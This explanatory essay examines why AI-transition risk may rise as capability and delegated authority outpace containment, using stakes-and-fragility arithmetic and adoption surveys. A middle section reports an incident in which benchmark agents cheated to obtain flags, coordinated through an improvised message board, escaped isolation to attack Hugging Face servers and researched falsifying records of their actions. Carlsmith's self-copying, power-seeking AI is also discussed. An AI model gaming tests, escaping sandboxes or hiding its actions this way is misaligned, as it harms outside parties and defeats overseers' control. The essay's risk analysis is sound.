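# Rising stakes and institutional strain during the AI transition, and how fast they could grow

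## The argument and the terms it uses

The AI transition is the period between today's artificial intelligence and a world in which AI systems do most of the important work and make most of the important decisions. One argument is that this period will become more dangerous as it goes on if people get better at catching and undoing AI mistakes more slowly than the systems gain power. As the systems become more capable and companies and governments give them more authority, a mistake that would once have produced a bad paragraph now erases data or moves money.

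In steps, the argument runs:

1. More capable AI systems can do more damage when they fail.
2. Institutions give AI systems more authority as the systems improve.
3. The ability to contain failures grows more slowly than capability and authority do.
4. So the danger rises as the transition proceeds.

The argument comes with a claim that the pace of the transition is very uncertain but a single sudden jump is unlikely. The argument and the claim are logically independent. Someone could expect a jump and still accept the four steps for the years before it, or expect decades of smooth progress and reject the four steps because they think safety will keep up.

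Writers in this field often set out their arguments as numbered premises. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the case for an AI catastrophe into six premises, gave each a rough probability conditional on the ones before it, and multiplied them to get about 5 percent by 2070. He raised that estimate to over 10 percent a year later. The four steps above compare trends, and the answer depends on which trend is faster, so there are no probabilities to multiply.

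### What the premises claim

The word "can" matters in the premise about damage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because harm comes from the interaction between what a model can do, what attackers do with it, and how vulnerable real systems are. A model that can write malicious code does no damage while it is isolated from other systems, but few models are still isolated. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a shift in AI risk from information to action. Early harms were biased classifications and confident falsehoods (real harms, as the wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT show). An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can also act on its output by completing a financial transaction, deleting records or switching on physical equipment.

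Delegated authority is what an AI system may do without a person approving each step. AI companies have delegated the most. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the delegation of AI research into execution of the work, review of the work, and decisions about what to do and what to release. Agents do nearly all of the execution and a growing share of the review. Decision-making has been delegated less, and people still set the high-level direction, though by Anthropic's count its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

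Simple arithmetic explains the pressure to keep automating. If agents do nine tenths of a process instantly, the remaining human tenth limits the speed-up to ten times. Handing over half of that tenth raises the limit to twenty. Each further step adds more speed than the one before, so companies give up more by holding back the further automation has gone, especially when competitors don't hold back. The companies' figures are voluntary self-reports, and software companies that build AI are surely an extreme case. In ordinary workplaces, people may hand over authority less deliberately. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) classifies risk scenarios for workplace agents and puts 21.3 percent of them under the erosion of workers' abilities; 97 percent of those arise where the agent assists a person rather than replacing one. Agents that suggest next steps and flag priorities make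 workers give up their own judgment faster. These percentages count scenarios and don't measure how often this happens in practice, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means authority can pass to a system without anyone deciding to hand it over.

Containment means noticing a failure, deciding what to do, and stopping and reversing it before it causes damage. Institutional strain occurs when institutions must do these things faster than they can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, illustrates why strain might grow. If the past century's technology had arrived in a decade, and people had been no quicker than they are, it would have been like living through the real century with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. If events had also run ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted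 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

The premise does not hold equally everywhere. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. Biology looks worse for the defender because, although AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. Some of today's weakness in containment is due to neglect. Many deployed agents still lack sandboxing (running in an isolated environment) and rollback (a way to undo what they did), as *The Law of Stop* notes, though both are old software techniques.

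### The bookkeeping

One line of arithmetic keeps the premises apart:

**expected loss per year = N × F × S**

N is the number of failures per year. F is fragility, the chance that a failure escapes containment. S is the stakes, the average loss from a failure that escapes. The formula is meant to explain the argument and is not a model from the literature, and the numbers that follow are invented.

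Suppose a large firm's AI systems fail 100 times a year, 2 percent of the failures escape containment, and each escape costs $50 million. The expected loss is 100 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $100 million a year. If all three quantities double, to 200 failures, 4 percent and $100 million, the expected loss rises eightfold (2 × 2 × 2) to $800 million a year. Someone tracking only the number of failures would badly underestimate this increase.

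There is some reason to expect the three to move together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes how an error can spread through approval, operations, risk control and customer service once model outputs inform decisions inside an organisation. Connecting a model to more of those functions creates more opportunities for failure, more ways for an error to get past the people who might have caught it, and greater potential losses.

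But the conclusion fails if failures or fragility fall fast enough to offset the rising stakes. If the stakes double to $100 million while better safety work cuts failures from 100 to 40 and fragility stays at 2 percent, the expected loss drops to $80 million, below where it started. In general, the loss rises from one year to the next only if the three growth factors multiply to more than one. If stakes double every year, N × F has to halve every year to keep the loss constant.

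The first three steps, as worded, do not quite establish the fourth because they leave out N. A more capable system may well make fewer mistakes per task, and that could outweigh slow progress on containment. But growth in the number of tasks could cancel this gain. If reliability per task improves tenfold and people run ten times as many tasks, N stays the same. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's own figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. The argument depends on whether reliability improves faster than the number of tasks grows, which is an empirical question.

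S has to be an average over the failures that escape, because an average over all failures can be badly misleading. Suppose 99 of 100 failures are minor, each with a 1 percent chance of escaping and a cost of $1 million, and one is major, with a 50 percent chance of escaping and a cost of $10 billion. The true expected loss is about $5 billion. Multiplying the number of failures by their average chance of escaping and their average cost gives about $150 million, roughly a thirtieth of the true figure. With AI, the worst failures might also be the hardest to contain, in which case average figures for "AI incidents" would be a very poor guide to the expected loss.

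The formula also suits losses from which people recover. A yearly average is an awkward way to describe a permanent catastrophe, which happens only once. The evidence is also thinnest for permanent catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) locates the greatest uncertainty in the progression from severe disruption to permanent outcomes, and treats future autonomy, delegated authority and the effectiveness of safeguards as open questions. The four steps can hold even if no permanent catastrophe follows.

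### Three meanings of "more dangerous"

"The transition is becoming more dangerous" could mean three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

It could mean that the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a failure occurs and escapes containment, is higher. As long as such escapes are rare, this rate is close to N × F per year. It describes risk at a particular time, as in the claim that next March is riskier than last March.

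Or it could mean that the total risk over the whole period is higher, which also depends on how long the period lasts. A hazard of 1 percent a year for twenty years adds up to an 18 percent chance of at least one disaster, while a hazard of 3 percent a year for five years adds up to 14 percent. The shorter transition is three times as dangerous at any given moment but somewhat safer overall. Forecasts for a fixed window are totals of this kind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophic outcome meant at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm. These estimates are alarming if the experts are right, but they don't show whether the risk is higher in 2029 than in 2026.

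The remaining meaning concerns the state of the world when the most capable systems arrive. A society could avoid disaster in every year before then and still be poorly placed to handle them. Chan and colleagues worry that as people take less part in AI research, they will lose the expertise to identify and fix problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that some measures, such as agreements to share power or reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only before those systems arrive. Neither problem would necessarily show up in a count of failures. A series of contained accidents may even leave a society better prepared, by teaching regulators and engineers things they could not have learned in quiet years.

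Steps 1 to 3 bear most directly on the danger at a given moment. Fragility affects the hazard rate, and the stakes affect the expected loss. Total risk also depends on how long the period lasts, and the final position also depends on what institutions learn or lose along the way.

### The claim about speed

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, or the acceleration that leads there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two established ways to measure it. (Language models drafted most of that text, and the researchers then checked and revised it.) The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoff by its duration, with decades to centuries as slow, months to years as moderate, and minutes to days as fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth, and called a takeoff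 slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even a slow takeoff by Christiano's standard would bring the fastest economic growth in history. The two measures can also give different results if capabilities advance rapidly inside a laboratory before anyone outside uses them.

A discontinuity, or sudden jump, is a single step that brings as much progress as many years at the previous rate. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve their successors. Such a loop can produce very fast progress without a discontinuity if it speeds up gradually.

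Arguments about speed constantly use two measures of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, but Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* cautions that the best-known analysis based on it uses data that outsiders cannot see. The second measure, a model's time horizon, is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in 2025.

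Some of the uncertainty about pace comes from how the questions are worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. These dates ought to be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Better wording would not remove the disagreement, though, because people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions.

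When growth is exponential, small changes in how fast things accelerate make dramatic differences in when they happen, as the blogger Zvi observes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working year takes about eight doublings in task length. At one doubling every seven months, the pace METR found for time horizons from 2019 to 2025, that would take four years and eight months. At one every four months, the rate Pistillo and colleagues give for capabilities in 2026, it would take two years and eight months.

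### From sudden takeover to gradual change

The older picture of AI danger centered on self-improving machines and had little to do with institutions under strain. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted machines clever enough to improve their own intelligence. Each improvement would help them find the next, and they would soon leave people far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". By 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing for a version, nicknamed "FOOM", in which a single project's capabilities rapidly outpace the rest of the world. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, also took Good's idea as its starting point.

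Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea a more careful form. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to the relevant chapter, machine intelligence in his model passes human level and then reaches a "crossover", after which most of the inputs to its further growth come from the AI itself. Later it matches the whole of human civilisation. One commenter on the guide found the case for a fast takeoff weak because developers would probably have used up the easy gains, such as spare hardware and unread text, before AI reached human level.

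That objection has held up well. Over the following decade, much of the discussion moved to scenarios in which change is spread over years. Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) became the standard case against a sudden jump, and later work on gradual disempowerment described people losing influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles. Several writers complained that the arguments for worry had changed. Carlsmith agreed only in part. He thought the core argument had stayed the same, that advanced agents would be powerful and, with bad objectives, might have reason to disempower people. He also thought it had never depended on a sudden or concentrated takeoff. This seems right. Both sides of the takeoff debate expected very rapid progress once machines could do AI research better than people, and they disagreed mostly about how much would happen before then.

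The change of picture matters for the four steps because they require a long period in which institutions delegate, fail and fall behind. There would be no such period if one system went from harmless to unstoppable in a weekend. Pistillo and colleagues say that the dangers of delegation do not depend on recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion, and could begin to appear today.

The sudden account still has defenders. A critic of *The Problem*, an essay presenting the case of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it "effectively leans on very fast takeoff speeds". The gradual account, meanwhile, has become much less reassuring than its name suggests. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, now expects much faster capability gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.

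## How capability and delegated authority raise the cost of failure

Stakes are the size of the loss when a failure escapes containment, regardless of how often that happens. A nuclear plant that almost never fails therefore has higher stakes than a spam filter that fails every day.

The stakes of an AI system depend on what it can do, what people permit it to do, how many copies of it act at once, and whether anyone can reverse the damage. A second line of arithmetic, again only a device for explanation, shows how these fit together:

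**loss from one escaped failure = D × T × K**

D is the damage one copy does per hour, T is the number of hours until people have undone it, and K is the number of copies that fail together. Capability and permission both affect D, because a system can do harm only through actions it is both able and in a position to take. T depends on how reversible the damage is. Someone can delete a bad paragraph in seconds, but a death can't be undone, so T is infinite and the product D × T × K stops making sense.

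### One error rate, four levels of authority

Suppose a power company gives its grid operator an AI system that gets one decision in 10,000 wrong and never improves. All the figures here are invented.

At first the system only advises. The operator asks it which line a repair crew can safely switch off, reads the answer and writes the order herself. If the answer is wrong and she doesn't catch the mistake, one town loses power, at a cost of $1 million an hour. She switches the line back on after an hour, so the loss is $1 million.

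Later the system drafts her orders. It writes whole switching plans, with dozens of steps across a region, and she reads and signs each one. Its permissions have hardly changed, because nothing happens without her signature. But the company now uses more of its capability, and a mistake in one step can black out the region, which costs $10 million an hour. She still corrects the mistake within an hour, so the loss is $10 million.

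Then the system starts issuing the orders itself, and she has thirty seconds to veto each one. The plans are no worse than before, but when she misses a bad one, the system keeps issuing orders based on a false picture of the grid, without waiting for her signature. By the time she takes over, the region needs a full restart, which takes eight hours and brings the loss to $80 million. The wider permission has made the damage harder to reverse. It has probably raised fragility too, since thirty seconds is not long to spot an error, but that affects how often errors get through, not how much damage each one does.

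Finally, twenty grids run the same system. If the copies make their mistakes at different times, each failure still costs $80 million, but there are twenty times as many. But copies of one model share its blind spots, so the same freak weather could trip all twenty on the same evening. K is then 20 and the loss is $1.6 billion. Even that is too low, because a blacked-out grid can often restart by drawing power from its neighbours, which are now dark as well. If the restart takes a day instead of eight hours, the loss is $4.8 billion.

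The model makes as many mistakes per decision at the end as it did at the beginning, so a company that tracked only the error rate would miss the increase in expected loss. To keep the expected loss at its starting level, the error rate would have to fall from one in 10,000 to one in 48 million. The example understates the case for automation in some ways. Real grids have automatic relays that disconnect overloaded lines regardless of what anyone orders, and a fast automatic controller might prevent far more blackouts than it causes.

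### When the failure resists correction

Carlsmith argues that errors with sufficiently powerful AI agents could prolong themselves, which a blackout does not do. The harm from a bridge failure or a rocket explosion stays limited, but an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory becomes harder to contain as it spreads. He thinks the virus is the better comparison for a capable system that pursues power its designers never meant it to have. Such a system might copy itself and, unlike radioactive contamination, would work against the people trying to stop it. In terms of the formula, T and K would keep growing after the failure began.

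This leaves much less room for trial and error. Aviation became safe partly because engineers learned from crashes that society could survive. A facility storing a virus that might kill nearly everyone would need to withstand even a nuclear attack, which bridges are not built to do. Carlsmith finds the record of high-security laboratories and nuclear weapons facilities "very far from comforting".

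His comparison applies to systems that plan, understand their situation and have objectives that conflict with those of the people in charge. Most of his report is about whether developers are likely to build and deploy such systems. The comparison doesn't apply to a model that merely misjudges the load on an electrical transformer, so we can use the virus to judge how bad one kind of failure could be, but we can learn little from it about AI errors in general.

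Carlsmith also explains why withholding permission may protect less than it seems to. People constantly work with others whose aims differ from their own, and manage this by limiting what those others can do. If Carlsmith hired a contractor, Bob, who wanted money for himself, he could withhold access to the company bank account. But this works only while Bob is a poor hacker. If Bob were a better one, he might get into the account anyway, and Carlsmith might not find out.

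### The Hugging Face incident

Something like this happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used weaker safeguards than on its public products because it wanted to learn what the models were capable of. An internal research model was mainly responsible for the incident.

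OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave one another messages through a software service they all used. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR. They count roughly 1,200 agents that used this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

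The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Most had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they reasoned that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the damage described in OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. All of this rests on OpenAI's account, because the investigation that Greenblatt (2026) discusses did not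 cover the extent of the compromise.

Nobody had given the agents permission for any of this. A system's access, meaning what it can actually reach, can exceed the permissions people grant it. A grid operator who only allows a model to give advice controls its permissions, but she controls its access only if the model can't get around the barriers.

The environment seems to have mattered as well as the models' capability. The shared service had its own internet connection, and the agents found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the public internet. Stricter isolation might have stopped the same models, and weaker models would probably have made no progress in the same environment. The number of copies also helped make the failure possible, whereas in the grid example extra copies multiply the damage from an error. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together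 reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some of them risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the rest.

The models also behaved differently, and raw ability may not explain why. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was comparable in scale to the research model and took part in the same tests, but Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. This is only weak evidence without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, but it fits OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded the research model for probing beyond the limits of its environment. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) as of security. Axios'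 *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

In 2021, Carlsmith called this sort of event "unintentional deployment", meaning that a system gets out of its test environment and gains influence in the world without anyone releasing it. His picture of an adversary fits the agents less well. They researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The stakes also turned out to be modest. Companies can replace credentials and rebuild servers, though they can't recall data that someone has copied.

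### What adoption surveys measure

OpenAI's test was an extreme setting, and most organisations use AI for much more routine work. The best surveys measure whether organisations use AI at all.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 percent did between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms expected the figure to reach 22 percent within six months. It was 22 percent at the end of July 2026, roughly on schedule, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026), an article for the Minneapolis Fed. Larger firms use AI more, and 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

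Until November 2025 the Census question covered only the use of AI "in producing goods or services", so older figures are not comparable with these. The wording of the question and the choice of who answers it can also greatly affect the results. A Federal Reserve (2026) note, summarised by TechInformed, compares three surveys. Around the end of 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be roughly right, because a few large firms employ many people and employees often use chatbots without their employer's knowledge.

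For *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), McKinsey asked people whether their organisations were "scaling" agents, a later phase than trying them out. The online survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27 percent in 2025 to 40 percent in 2026, as ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports. Among smaller organisations it stayed at 22 percent. Within any single function the shares were much lower, from 12 percent in IT down to 3 percent in manufacturing. McKinsey surveyed individuals, over a third of them at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, so its results are weak evidence about the typical firm.

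None of these figures measures what the AI is allowed to do on its own. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter and a lender whose agent approves loans would both tell the Census Bureau that they use AI.

The evidence on delegated authority is thinner, but it suggests that ordinary firms have given AI little of it. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 percent of firms using AI did so only to support people in their tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. About 10 percent of the businesses in the sample responded, so these figures deserve some caution. In a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation survey of small-business workers, described in MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, just 6 percent of AI users said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement.

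In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses. In this unusually keen group, 86 percent used AI but only 18 percent used agents, as The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports. About 74 percent of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), so each employee decides what to hand over to AI.

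### The case that authority will spread slowly

These low figures fit an objection by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy as electricity did, over decades. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies then have to turn them into products, people have to adopt the products, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Each stage can go only so fast. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned whole factories around the production line.

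They are sceptical of headline adoption figures for the same reason. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so little that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Long-range forecasts may reflect a similar gap between ability and use. AI researchers expected the full automation of labour much later than machines that outperform humans at every task, and Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

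Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions are slowest to trust AI with authority where mistakes would do the most harm. They had earlier compiled about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. A major reason was safety, since it is hard to foresee all the ways a complex model can go wrong. The development of self-driving cars has been similarly cautious. The program AlphaZero learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because nobody could safely put them on the roads a million times to see what happened.

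If this is right, the grid operator's system may only give advice for many years. Institutions would still delegate more to AI as it improved, but how quickly they did so would depend on its reliability. Capability could grow much faster than reliability without raising the stakes much.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, the ability to absorb a failure and recover from it whatever the cause, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They give the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading probably played a part. Financial markets responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Spare transformers and staff who can restart a grid by hand would help the power company in a similar way. They would shorten T whether the blackout came from an AI system or an ice storm. That gives resilience an advantage over drastic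 measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence, which they think would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But resilience helps only when recovery is possible, so it is much more useful against blackouts than against anything resembling Carlsmith's virus.

The claim that institutions withhold authority from unreliable systems holds only when they know the systems are unreliable. In one of the essay's own examples, the health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This flaw was hard to see until hospitals were using the tool, so they hadn't withheld authority from it.

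Carlsmith accepts that the incentives for caution are strong. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Customers also won't buy a housecleaning robot that kills cats. For that reason he worries less about systems that visibly misbehave than about systems that behave well enough to look worth deploying. The grid operator still cares about errors, but she lets the system issue orders because its drafts have been good for a year. Better reliability means fewer failures per decision, but it also leads people to give systems decisions with higher stakes.

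### Where adoption could be faster

Software agents may spread faster than electric motors, which took decades because firms had to redesign their factories. An agent can use the same screens and forms as a clerk, and a supplier can add it to a program the firm already runs. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 54 percent of the owners who used AI used features built into existing software. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) accepts that there may be delays but argues that adoption can still be fast, and feel sudden, once a technology is good enough.

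Surveys so far give this reply partial support. Human Progress' *Regional businesses are adopting AI without widespread layoffs* cites a regional survey in which the share of service firms using AI rose from 40 percent to more than 60 percent in a year, though usually only a small share of their workers used it. The national Census figure rose by four percentage points in about eight months. If it kept rising at that rate, half of American firms would be using AI in a little under five years. New technologies rarely spread at a constant rate, but that would be much faster than electrification, though much slower than enthusiasts expect. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* cites evidence that generative AI is spreading as rapidly as personal computers did in the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor think such comparisons make AI's spread look more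 impressive than it is, because computers were expensive, while chatbots can be free.

The behaviour of AI developers is a better reply, because they are the first users of their own systems and don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt them. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a second-hand summary of a METR report, describes Google using AI to write core infrastructure code and OpenAI reporting AI assistance in every department.

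Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks come primarily from deployment, not development, so faster progress in the laboratory is not directly relevant to its impact. The Hugging Face incident challenges this view, because a research model that OpenAI had not released broke into another company's servers. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their own models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running thousands of agents under reduced safeguards is already a kind of deployment, and that an organisation with tighter security would not have allowed it. They may well be right, but if deployment begins on the developer's own network, the slow spread of AI through the rest of the economy does not delay it.

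## How institutions become fragile when AI changes quickly

Fragility, the chance that a failure escapes containment, depends on a race between the failure and the people responding to it. People contain a failure when

**detection time + decision time + action time < spread time**

Detection time runs from the start of a failure until someone notices it. Decision time is how long people need to agree on what to do, and action time is how long they need to do it. Spread time runs from the start of the failure until it has done damage that nobody can confine or reverse.

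Suppose an intruder steals a bank employee's password and uses it to look for the customer database. (The figures here are invented.) The security team notices after six hours, a manager takes two hours to decide whether to shut down the servers, and the shutdown takes another hour. That nine-hour response is fast enough to stop a human intruder who needs three days to find and copy the database. The same response is too slow if the intruder uses an AI agent that needs only four hours.

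Fragility is the share of failures that an institution responds to too slowly to contain. Suppose the bank takes nine hours to respond and suffers 100 intrusions a year, of which 5 would spread in under nine hours and another 15 in nine to eighteen. If AI halves every spread time, the bank will fail to contain those 15 as well, and its fragility will rise from 5 to 20 percent. If no intrusions had fallen in the nine-to-eighteen-hour range, the same speed-up would not have changed its fragility. The effect of faster AI therefore depends on how many failures an institution was only narrowly containing before, and few institutions track their near misses.

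*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point about the "capability-control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can do to monitor and stop them. A widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have had plenty of margin. A constant gap may also already be unsafe. Capability and control have no agreed common measure, but response time and spread time can both be measured in hours. Comparing these times is little use when harm is irreversible from the start, as with a missile fired by mistake, because the spread time is zero and only prevention helps.

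### Response lag

Each part of a response takes time, and faster AI doesn't automatically shorten it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises guidance on AI agents from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The guidance warns that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions. Agents also have so many tools and possible behaviours that it is hard to explain why an agent acted as it did, which probably slows the decision about how to respond.

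When work increases, delays can grow much faster than the workload. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organisations to expect a surge of urgent software updates as AI speeds up the discovery of security flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. For example, a hospital IT team that can install 50 updates a week would keep up if 45 arrived each week. If the workload rose by a third, to 60, the backlog would grow by ten a week. After twenty weeks, 200 updates would be waiting, and a new one would take four weeks to reach the front instead of days. The delay would also keep growing. The team could install the most urgent updates first, which would help a lot if it knew which ones they were.

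Real delays can be much longer than that. In the Medicare portal case, a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme was accessed on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The dates don't show how much of that time was spent noticing the access and how much was spent deciding whom to tell. The government couldn't respond until it heard about the access, so for the government the whole delay was detection time. Since April 2025, Switzerland has required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks within 24 hours (Swissinfo, *Almost one attack a day reported on critical Swiss infrastructures*, 2026). But operators can only report attacks they have noticed, so such a rule shortens only the delay after discovery.

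Legislation takes longer still. The European Union had planned to apply the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, from August 2026, but then delayed them by 16 months to December 2027. If time horizons double every four months, they would double four times during that delay, and the best models would go from completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours to completing tasks that take 32 hours. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, the tasks would become about five times as long.

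Harm doesn't necessarily double when the time horizon does, because it also depends on what people let the model do, who uses it, and how quickly others respond. If a company uses a model only to draft job advertisements, a horizon sixteen times as long may add no harm. Harm can also rise abruptly. If breaking into a certain network takes a skilled person about 20 hours, an attacker gains little when models go from two-hour tasks to four-hour tasks, but may gain a great deal when they go from 16-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks. Defenders benefit from longer horizons too. Many of the EU's duties concern problems such as biased hiring decisions, which a model can make in seconds. So the four doublings indicate how much the technology could change during the delay, but not how much harm the delay will cause. Companies that have longer to prepare may also comply better.

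Institutions that are supposed to check one another can also fall behind at different rates. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, observes that the legislative and judicial branches of the US government have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive. He warns that these two branches may be unable to restrain the executive if it starts to work at the speed of AI.

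### Lost skills and missing fallbacks

When a company hands routine cases to an AI system and keeps people for the hard ones, its staff get less practice. It also hires fewer beginners, because beginners used to learn on the routine cases. Over the years the experts retire, and nobody updates the instructions for doing the work by hand. When the system eventually fails, the company takes longer to notice because fewer people can recognise a bad answer, and longer to respond because nobody is ready to take over.

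Institutions can start to become fragile before AI is able to do the job. When firms and workers expect machines to take over a skill, they have less reason to invest in learning it, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls "anticipatory disinvestment". The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. If the AI then arrives late or works badly, the institution doesn't have enough skilled people to do the work without it.

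Some employment figures fit this account. An opinion article in Daily Maverick cites a Stanford study of American payroll data, which found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. In France, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 has fallen by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, compared with 8 percent in the least exposed. According to the article, these studies cannot establish how much of the change AI caused. They also measure jobs rather than skills, but a profession that hires few young people now will later have few experienced workers in mid-career.

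Institutions can keep their staff able to work without AI if they are willing to pay for regular training. Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators even though autopilots do most of the flying. A bank could likewise make its staff process loans by hand one day a month, though in most years the expense would bring no visible benefit.

### Reliance on the same few models

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system to schedule operations, and each system fails on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten systems fail on the same day is practically zero. If all ten run on the same model and the failures come from that model, they all fail together on three or four days a year.

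The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but failures are much harder to contain when they happen together. As with the blacked-out power grids, no neighbour can help, and the supplier's engineers have ten emergencies at once. A backup from another company doesn't help if it is built on the same model.

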